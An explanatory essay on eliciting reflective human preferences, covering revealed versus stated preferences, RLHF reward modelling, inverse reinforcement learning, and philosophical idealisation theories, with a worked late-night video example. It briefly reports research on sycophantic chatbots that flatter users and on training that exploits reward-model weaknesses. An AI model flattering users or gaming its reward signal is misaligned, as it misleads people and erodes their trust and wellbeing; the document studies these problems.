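# Eliciting reflective human preferences that hold up as values change

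## What is a reflective preference?

A reflective preference is a preference that a person holds, or would hold, after adequate information and thought, though philosophers dispute what counts as adequate thought. A preference here means one person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. Philosophers and economists have long used the idea to distinguish what people do from what they would stand by. It matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn what people want from what people pick, click or approve on the spot, whether or not they later stand by those choices.

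AI alignment research, which aims to fit AI systems to human values, often does not make this distinction. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 much-cited papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described "values", while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. They also classed 53% of the papers as treating values as static. The last figure is uncertain, because two readers of the same paper agreed on this classification only about half the time, and papers that did not explain value change also counted as static.

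### Choosing, saying, enjoying, endorsing

What someone wants can mean several things, and the most visible is what they choose. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. The inference often works. A shopper who keeps choosing tea over coffee at the same price probably prefers tea. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a case where it may not work. A party guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the eating alone, so even a well-meaning host can make matters worse. So can an online platform that sincerely wants happy users but judges their happiness by the time they spend on it.

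In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from "normative preferences", meaning a person's actual interests. They list passive choice and choices between now and later among the conditions that tend to make the two differ. A video feed that autoplays the next clip late in the evening involves both.

People can also say what they want, which researchers call a stated preference. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compares what people say they want with what they choose. Young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they would on social media. They also divided a budget of coins among the posts, giving more coins to the kinds of content they wanted more of. The study counted anyone who engaged with low-quality news but gave that category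 one coin or none as having a gap between stated and revealed preferences. Both measures are quick, though, and a person can state a preference by dividing coins with hardly any thought.

Enjoyment is also different from reflective preference. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a decision, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad the experience feels. People can report the feeling as it happens or afterwards, but they make systematic errors when they look back, sometimes badly enough that they come to prefer an option that has no advantage over the alternative. Someone can also enjoy an evening and disapprove of it on reflection, or sit through a tedious one at a relative's bedside and be glad to have gone.

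Endorsement on reflection is approval after thought, whether of a choice, a preference or a change in one's preferences. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) distinguish it from stated preference because people often cannot produce it on demand; they form it as they weigh their goals and how they want to spend their attention. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts prompts people, while they scroll, to say what they want more or less of. In a ten-day trial with 15 users, those who got the prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative themselves.

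The prompts may have drawn out considered views that people already held but had not voiced, or they may equally have helped to form those views. A trial with 15 people cannot distinguish between the two. A preference that forms as someone answers, and so depends partly on how the question is put, is called a constructed preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that such preferences are common. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about survival rates than when they read about death rates, although the probabilities were identical. Telling existing preferences from constructed ones is difficult for every method of elicitation, meaning any procedure for finding out preferences, from watching clicks to holding long interviews.

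### Desires about desires

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what it is to endorse a motive, while asking what distinguishes persons from other creatures. As course notes from Pomona College explain, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt gives most weight to a narrower kind of second-order desire, the second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves the person to act.

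Frankfurt's examples show why he distinguishes second-order volitions from other second-order desires. A doctor wants to feel a craving for a drug in order to understand addicted patients, but does not want to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. An unwilling addict craves the drug and takes it, but wants the craving not to determine what he does. Another addict, a "wanton" in Frankfurt's terms, has the same craving but has never formed a view about whether it should determine what he does. A record of only their drug-taking would be the same for both addicts.

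If a desire needs endorsement from a second-order desire before it counts as what the person really wants, the second-order desire would seem to need endorsement too, and so on. Frankfurt changed his answer to this regress more than once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed first to "decisive commitments" and later to satisfaction, an absence of restlessness or resistance towards the motive. Satisfaction ends the regress, but it can have a troubling history. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman whose upbringing taught her that women ought to be subordinate to men, and who reflects on her life, feels no resistance and judges it good.

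Other accounts, described in the encyclopedia's main entry, *Personal Autonomy* (2002), locate the person's standpoint in judgements about what is worth doing, in long-term plans, or in what the person cares about. In their strict form, these accounts require only that the motive fit the standpoint, regardless of where the standpoint came from or how well informed it is. Some rival accounts also require that the person's motives respond to the reasons there actually are, and others that the person can evaluate and revise those motives by reasoning. The woman in the example meets the strict requirement but may well fail the added ones. Another family of theories considers an idealised person with full information instead of the actual person. All of these disagreements recur whenever someone has to say how much thought is "adequate".

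A simpler worry, which the Pomona notes raise as a question for students, is that second-order desires may not always be what a person really wants. Someone brought up to think rest is laziness might want to be rid of the desire to rest, but be better off following it.

### How a machine learns from comparisons

Machine learning uses a much simpler notion of preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts change. The person comparing them preferred the second answer.

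The usual statistical model for such data is the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952. It gives each option a score, r, and makes the probability of choosing A over B

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite choice cancels the denominator, and taking the natural logarithm leaves

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = r(A) − r(B).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, so the log-odds equal the difference in scores. If the scores are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the odds of choosing A are about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

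Engineers then fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so that the comparisons people actually made come out as probable as possible. The reward model stands in for a reward function, the rule that scores what the system does. Next, they train the system to produce responses with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour:

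average score − τ × (distance from the earlier behaviour).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, training can push the system towards exploiting weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers. The method can also run repeatedly. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the 2017 version by Paul Christiano and colleagues as a loop of collecting comparisons of recent behaviour, refitting the reward model and training the system again.

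The scores are easy to overinterpret. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and warns that a labeller may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that paid raters mostly judge how well a response meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than reporting what they want themselves. Their judgements are a reasonable guide within that task but a poor guide to what anybody wants from life. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when many raters contribute, the single fitted score reflects a particular way of combining their judgements, not a neutral "human preference".

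### The late-night viewer

In an invented example, a user can keep watching short videos at midnight or stop. Over 30 evenings, the user keeps watching on 24 and stops on 6. The score difference that best fits these choices is ln(24/6), or about 1.39 in favour of watching.

Each morning, the user also says whether watching was, or would have been, the right choice the night before. The user endorses watching on 6 of the 30 mornings and stopping on the other 24, so the same formula now gives ln(6/24), about −1.39.

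Suppose an engineer trains a system on each record in turn. The system can either play another video or end the session, and it starts out doing each half the time. For the training objective above, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

| Record | Watch / stop | Score difference | Plays another video (τ = 1) | Plays another video (τ = 0.5) |
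|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices at midnight | 24 / 6 | +1.39 | 80% | 94% |
| Answers in the morning | 6 / 24 | −1.39 | 20% | 6% |
| Both pooled | 30 / 30 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The arithmetic is right in every row. With a weaker penalty, the trained system becomes more one-sided than the user ever was, in a direction that depends on which record the engineer chose. The pooled row is arguably the worst of the three because it describes someone who is indifferent, while this user has strong and opposite preferences at midnight and at breakfast. The Bradley-Terry formula treats inconsistency only as chance variation around a fixed score, so it can't represent a person whose preferences conflict in a predictable way.

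The morning answers are not necessarily the user's reflective preferences. The user gives them while tired, from memory, and perhaps in a hurry or with an eye to what sounds respectable. If asked on a Sunday, with time to think, the same user might defend watching an hour of videos after a late shift and regret only the nights that ran to three hours. The morning answers are a different kind of evidence from the midnight choices. How much better they are depends on what "adequate thought" requires, and collecting more of either won't settle that.

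### Why answers differ over time

Suppose the same user watches on 21 evenings in a later month, instead of 24. The difference is probably due to chance. If the user has a steady 80% chance of watching each night, independent of the night before, the monthly count will fall between 20 and 28 about 96% of the time. This kind of variation is noise. It also occurs in people's answers, where researchers measure it as response instability, which is how often a person answers the same question differently when asked again. The way to handle noise is to collect more data and take an average.

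Chance alone, however, would almost never produce a month with 9 evenings. Perhaps the user's context has changed because they took a temporary job with early starts, in which case the old pattern will probably return when the job ends. Kanwal and Tran collect findings on how much context can affect choices: hunger and arousal change how people weigh risk and delay, scarcity makes them favour immediate relief, and people find it hard to refuse a reward they planned to forgo once it is close. The last effect might explain much of the difference between the user's preferences at midnight and in the morning. Averaging over contexts is a mistake because it yields a preference that the user has in none of them, so it is better to record the circumstances along with each choice.

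The same 9 evenings could also come from a value change, a lasting change in what the user cares about. Maybe the user now values clear-headed mornings regardless of their job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that such changes can come from, among other things, learning what one finds pleasant, reflection, slow drift, and deliberate effort, as when someone practises an art form to appreciate it better. Kanwal and Tran add changes that come with age. After a value change, the older data may no longer reflect what the user cares about, and a system that keeps averaging it in will serve the user's former values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues argue in *Moral Change or Noise?* that alignment should account for "legitimate" changes in people's moral views, but this leaves open which changes are legitimate.

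Counting evenings does not distinguish the early job from the new priority. One would have to wait until the job ended, or ask the user why. Even then the two can be hard to separate, since a few years of early mornings may be what leads somebody to care about them.

A designer who wants to serve this user's reflective preferences therefore has to decide whose verdict counts (the user's at midnight, the user's in the morning, or that of a better-informed version of the user) and how much thought should go into it. The designer also has to elicit that verdict without creating it through the way the question is asked. The record of the verdict needs updating as the user changes, which is difficult because the videos the system chose may have contributed to the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the point that a trained system can alter the comparisons people go on to make,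 so next month's data may partly reflect the effects of this month's training.

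## Why can an AI not simply read considered preferences off behaviour?

An AI system can often predict what someone will do next by observing their behaviour, but behaviour alone does not show which choices they would stand by. To infer this, the system needs assumptions about when and how people act against their considered views. Sometimes there may be no settled view to infer, because the person forms a preference only when the question comes up.

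### Preferences that depend on the question

The best-known evidence of such constructed preferences comes from experiments on gambling that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. A pair might be an almost certain $4 and a one-in-four chance of $16. People often chose to play the bet with the likely win, but many of them put a higher price on the long shot. A common explanation is that naming a sum of money draws attention to the size of the prize. Choosing and pricing are both behaviour, so an AI that learned these people's preferences from their choices would rank the bets in the opposite order to one that learned from their prices.

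Kanwal and Tran cite Slovic for the finding that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the options. Lichtenstein, Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1980 that people often have no settled view on unfamiliar or complicated questions. According to Kanwal and Tran, people also tend to value an option more after picking it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A record of choices may therefore partly reflect the effects of earlier choices.

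Inconsistent choices do not always mean that a person lacks a preference, though. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) describes a 1986 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people two decisions on one sheet of paper. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (84%) took the sure gain, and 87% gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 75% chance of losing $760 and a 25% chance of gaining $240. The other two options together give a 75% chance of losing $750 and a 25% chance of gaining $250, which is $10 better either way, but only 3% of people chose both.

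When Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with smaller stakes, they also showed people the combined bets, and nobody chose the worse one. The considered preference is obvious here, but counting the original choices would give the wrong answer.

### Feeds, phones and flattery

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a similar gap on Twitter, now X. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting how people would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all these tweets in random order and said, among other things,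 whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread). For political tweets they liked it less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to stated preferences for the feed as a whole, but the two conflicted for political tweets, although the difference in ratings was modest.

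Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by what the person said they wanted. The new feed was less angry. It was also less partisan and less politically hostile, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include, since each person had only about 20 tweets and the algorithm had picked half of them. Someone who asks for the tweets in the new feed may still, on reflection, be uneasy that it favours their own side.

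People can express a more considered preference by restricting what they can do later. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had an app on their phones that recorded screen time. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of six apps, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Between three and six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that part of the use was habit.

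The researchers also let about half the participants, chosen at random, set daily time limits, which in most cases they could not immediately override. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Access to the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day. From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is higher than 22 minutes because using the apps more today makes people want them more tomorrow. They define a self-control problem as using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance, so the 31% depends on treating the earlier plan as the preference that counts.

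People varied widely around that average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy paper on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. A system that assumed everyone wanted to cut down by a third would misread many of them. Overuse also does not make the apps harmful on balance. Allcott and colleagues put its cost to American users at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The experiment took place in 2020, before short videos had spread across the platforms, and the researchers guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective.

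Ratings can mislead a system too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbots that flatter their users or agree with them too readily. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received the endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Training a chatbot on such ratings would therefore reward flattery.

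Some of these people may really have been in the right, so it is harder to say whether the flattery served them worse. Cheng and colleagues have a stronger case in two other experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in situations in which online readers had judged the person to be at fault. Flattery had larger effects there. However, all three experiments compared flattery with a disapproving reply, so the criticism may account for part of the difference.

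*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering chatbots with neutral ones. In a study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. But over three weeks of regular conversations, people with a flattering chatbot reported slightly lower satisfaction with their social interactions than people with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate study, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Because the two studies had different participants, they do not show that the people who would choose flattery are the ones it harms.

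### Building human error into the model

If people make mistakes in regular ways, a system might be able to correct for them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually assumes that people do what they think is best, apart from random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds two systematic errors: people hold false beliefs, and they make plans that they later abandon. The paper gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a sign of what the smoker values could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about the values.

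They represented abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides an outcome's value by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. By this rule, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days counts as about 3.23 and $110 in 31 days as about 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the person takes the $100 instead.

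Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculates how likely a person with given preferences, beliefs and biases would be to take each action. They then gave every combination of these a starting probability and updated it with Bayes' rule:

P(preferences, beliefs, biases | actions) ∝ P(actions | preferences, beliefs, biases) × P(preferences, beliefs, biases).

In one example, a simulated person eats at a doughnut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian café on a third. The program gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, even though counting visits would favour the doughnut shop, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. That probability is not much better than even, and it rises if the program assumes from the start that random slips are rare.

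Evans and colleagues tested their approach against the judgements of 120 people. Those who saw someone set off towards the café and end up at the doughnut shop rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. They had already seen that person go to the café on earlier trips, which made temptation an easy guess. The program's agreement with them shows that it can infer what an onlooker would, but onlookers can be wrong about what other people want.

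### When a longer session is good news

Kleinberg and colleagues, whose party host could not tell whether to refill the crisps, propose a model of the same problem for online platforms. They describe a user as a combination of an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". After each video there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more, so the user wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Each of these is worth v on average, compared with W for whatever the user would otherwise be doing. Once the user has had enough, each video has a probability p of being tempting enough to keep them watching anyway. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding up the two parts gives

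net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if a visit is worth it on average. For example, suppose W is 1 and v is 3.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
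| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

A platform can lengthen a session from five videos to nine either by keeping the feed interesting for longer or by making it harder to stop watching. The first change nearly doubles the value to the user and the second cuts it by 40%, but a platform that observes only session length cannot tell the two apart. If it then raised p to 0.95, a visit would leave the user worse off than not visiting, and someone who had been watching more and more would suddenly quit.

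A platform need not remove everything tempting. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, in which case some increase in p can leave the user better off. Satisfaction surveys produce too little data to guide every recommendation, but they suggest using them to find out what kind of content a platform has. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, for example, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching, and the platform could help people to leave.

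Return visits are another possible source of evidence, because in this model system 2 decides whether to return. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues (2024) that uses the timing of people's return visits, rather than their clicks, to judge whether its recommendations fit their considered preferences. This works best if people come back because they valued the last visit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model, but Allcott and colleagues found that it matters. Someone who opens an app every night out of habit would look like a satisfied user. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also keener to return to a chatbot that flattered them. A platform could also get more return visits by making people dependent on it.

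Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. They need this assumption to draw any conclusions from their formulas about what is good for the user.

### The same behaviour, opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, however much behaviour a system observes. They suppose that the system already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. This behaviour is produced by a hidden reward function, R, which scores actions by how much the person values them, and a hidden "planner", which turns those scores into actions and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The system must infer both from the behaviour, and at least three very different pairs always fit.

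- **A rational planner with reward R.** Let R give a score of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation, and 0 to everything else. A planner that always picks the highest score reproduces the person's behaviour exactly.
- **An anti-rational planner with reward −R.** Whatever the person does now scores −1, and everything else still scores 0. A planner that always picks the lowest score reproduces the same behaviour.
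- **An indifferent planner with a reward of zero.** The planner simply contains a list of what the person does in each situation and ignores the scores. The behaviour is again the same, but this person values nothing.

The reversal in the second answer works for any account of a person, including the true one. If a planner p turns R into certain behaviour, then a planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative will turn −R into the same behaviour. More data cannot help, since the system already knows all the person's behaviour. This ambiguity is more serious than the one in the Bradley-Terry formula, where adding ten to every score left the ranking unchanged, because it can reverse the ranking. Whatever the system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

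When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward function. Any pair that fits can generate the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. Each of the three answers above needs only that description and a few extra lines of code, so all three are among the simplest possible.

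A realistic account of the person would probably be longer. It would have to include, for instance, how much irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the realistic account were short, its reversed version, with the opposite values, would be about as short. The proof holds for any reasonable programming language. The claim that a realistic account is longer is only a conjecture, though Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and can change within one person.

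The late-night viewer watched on 24 of 30 evenings. Possible explanations include that the viewer enjoys the videos and chooses well, that the viewer values sleep but tends to pick the worse option at midnight, and that the viewer cares about neither and acts on autopilot. The viewer's morning answers mostly favoured stopping, but they do not show which explanation is right, because giving an answer is also behaviour. A system could assume that people judge their need for sleep better in the morning than at midnight, and so conclude that the viewer wants to stop. That assumption is reasonable, but the 30 nights of data do not support it without a further assumption about when people are reliable.

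One could object that the theorem is a problem only for a system without common sense, since nobody seriously thinks the viewer is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann would accept much of this. They argue that people can judge what others want, and often agree, only because people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. They see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few such assumptions would let a system learn the rest from data. One modest assumption, that people on the whole pursue what they value, is enough to rule out the anti-rational viewer. But a night owl who enjoys the videos and a person who values sleep but gives in to temptation both satisfy that assumption, and the practical disagreement is about which of them the viewer is.

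A system might also learn people's biases from data, an approach that *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores. It would still need a starting assumption about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it until it fits the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

### How economists decide that a choice was a mistake

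Economists face a similar problem when they ask whether a policy, such as a tax on sugary drinks, makes people better off by their own standards. In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion based on choices instead of hidden preferences. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If choices conflict, the criterion gives no ranking. Economists can reduce these conflicts by setting aside choices they have reason to distrust, for instance because the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel call the remaining choices the welfare-relevant domain. The late-night viewer sometimes watches and sometimes stops, so the criterion ranks neither watching nor stopping above the other unless there is a reason to discard some of those choices.

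In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to what they call preference purification, which means correcting people's choices for error in order to recover their true preferences. They argue that it assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences are distorted by psychological flaws, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. For example, a diner might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. The diner may know everything relevant about both and reason perfectly well, yet still feel more like eating whichever comes first. In that case there is no error to correct, and perhaps no underlying ranking of cake and fruit.

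The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can treat mistaken choices as poor evidence of what is good for someone without supposing that there is a rational agent inside. Bernheim has also defended his approach, arguing that it starts from people's choices and does not require them to have consistent hidden preferences. These replies work well for cases like Tversky and Kahneman's two gambles, where people reject the worse combination as soon as they see it, so nobody needs a theory of an inner agent to call the original choices a mistake. They help less with the diner, because an economist has nothing to correct in the diner's choices.

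Economists also have trouble detecting mistakes in practice. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested three ways of detecting them in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice "improvable" if someone with the same information and goals, who could always find the best option, would have chosen differently. Most of the choices were between gambles. They also set tasks that looked like the gambles but involved no risk, so that there was a right answer to compare with.

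The usual method is to check whether people understood their options. This was reliable but incomplete, because it missed a substantial share of the wrong answers in the tasks without risk. Another method is to ask people how confident they are in their choices and distrust the ones they are unsure about. This was misleading, because people often reported low confidence when they did not know how a gamble would turn out or when they liked both options about equally.

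A newer method is to look for the same pattern of choices in tasks where it is clearly an error. By this test, people's tendency to avoid small gambles was a mistake, since they made similar choices when there was no risk to avoid. However, much of the similarity disappeared among people who had realised that those tasks involved no risk. The confidence method led to the opposite conclusion, that people were making a mistake when they did not avoid small gambles. Rabin and Bazerman also think that avoiding small gambles is usually a mistake, but their reason is that the gains and losses largely even out over a lifetime of small risks. People who accept this argument may well want to change their choices.

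Bernheim and colleagues think it is worse to label a sound choice a mistake than to miss a real mistake, because governments may use the label to overrule people. The same concern applies to an AI system that ends someone's video session because it has labelled watching a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues also doubt that evidence could ever show that someone has the wrong goals if that person understands the options and picks the best one by their own criteria.

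If the late-night viewer has lost track of time, or does not know that another video will play automatically, an AI has good reason to distrust their choice to keep watching. If they know how tired they will be and still think another hour is worth it, an AI that checks their understanding will find no reason to overrule them. The next morning they may disagree with that choice without having learned anything new, because sleep now matters more to them than the videos.

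## Is a reflective preference what a fully informed version of you would want?

Behaviour alone cannot show which choices a person would stand by, so many philosophers define what someone really wants as what they would want if they knew more and thought better. This approach is called idealisation. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the way to find out which of two pleasures is better is to ask people who have experienced both.

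Most of these philosophers were defining what is good for a person, which can differ from what the person prefers after reflection. A mother who knows all the risks may still want to give her son a kidney, and that preference is reflective even if the operation does her no good.

### Four definitions

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. For example, someone whose parents punished play may grow up with an aversion to relaxing. If the aversion would fade once they repeatedly and vividly reminded themselves that nobody will punish them now, it is irrational in Brandt's sense. He called this process value-free because it uses only facts and logic, and nobody tells the person what to want.

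One worry is that almost any learned desire might conceivably fade with enough repetition. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the exercise would actually weaken it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that what "would actually" happen is just as hypothetical as what conceivably could. That objection seems weak, since a therapist can try the exercise and see whether the desire fades. The more serious problem is that Brandt's test sorts desires by how hard they are to change. A phobia passes the test if no fact can weaken it, while a harmless wish to have dinner with friends might fade after long and vivid thought about digestion, and so fail.

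In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Roughly, something is good for A if A+ would want to want it if he were in A's position.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Railton adds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, and that Lonnie-Plus's advice only reflects those facts.

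In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989), David Lewis defines values in general as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. By valuing something, Lewis means desiring to desire it. His ideal conditions are less demanding than Railton's. Sobel points out that Lewis requires only that people imagine the thing with complete accuracy, which they can do without knowing every fact about the world.

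Michael Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* adds a requirement that a person's desires fit together. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith summarises his earlier theory as the view that what is desirable is what a person would want if their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Their beliefs must be free of ignorance and error, and their desires must form a coherent and unified set. For example, someone who wants to visit a friend in hospital and call on an elderly neighbour might come to want to help lonely people in general, because this broader desire would justify the other two.

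### Advice instead of example

Railton asks what A+, the fully informed version of A, would want for A, because what A+ wants for himself can be useless to A. A+ doesn't want more information, since he already has all of it, but A may badly need some. A 2012 LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. They should look up the times, but a fully informed version of them would not want to, because it already knows them. Treating the informed version's own wants as a guide to what the person should want is an example of what philosophers call the conditional fallacy.

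Smith makes the same move for a different reason, using an example he adapted from the philosopher Gary Watson. A player loses badly at squash and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting him. The rational version would therefore advise her to leave the court and calm down.

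The late-night viewer is in a similar position. A perfectly rational version of the viewer might watch one video and put the phone down, but the actual viewer would still be watching an hour later. The better advice may be to leave the phone in another room.

An adviser has to take some of a person's desires as given and correct others. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert (2016) argues that a craving for pickles is a reason to eat some, but a wish to drink from a glass is no reason to do so if the person thinks it contains gin and it actually contains petrol. Tubert's rule is to hold fixed the desires that do not depend on other desires, such as the craving, and to examine the ones that do. The wish to drink from the glass depends on a desire for gin and the false belief that the glass contains it.

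The rule works well for the petrol but less well for the viewer. The urge to see another video need not depend on any further desire, so the adviser has to hold it fixed. A good adviser would take the urge into account when deciding where the phone should go, but the rule doesn't determine whether satisfying it is worth anything to the viewer.

### Comparing lives that nobody could combine

Lonnie-Plus has an easy job because he only has to compare two drinks. An adviser judging which kind of life would be best for someone would have to know what each life is like, and Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that nobody could know this for every life at once.

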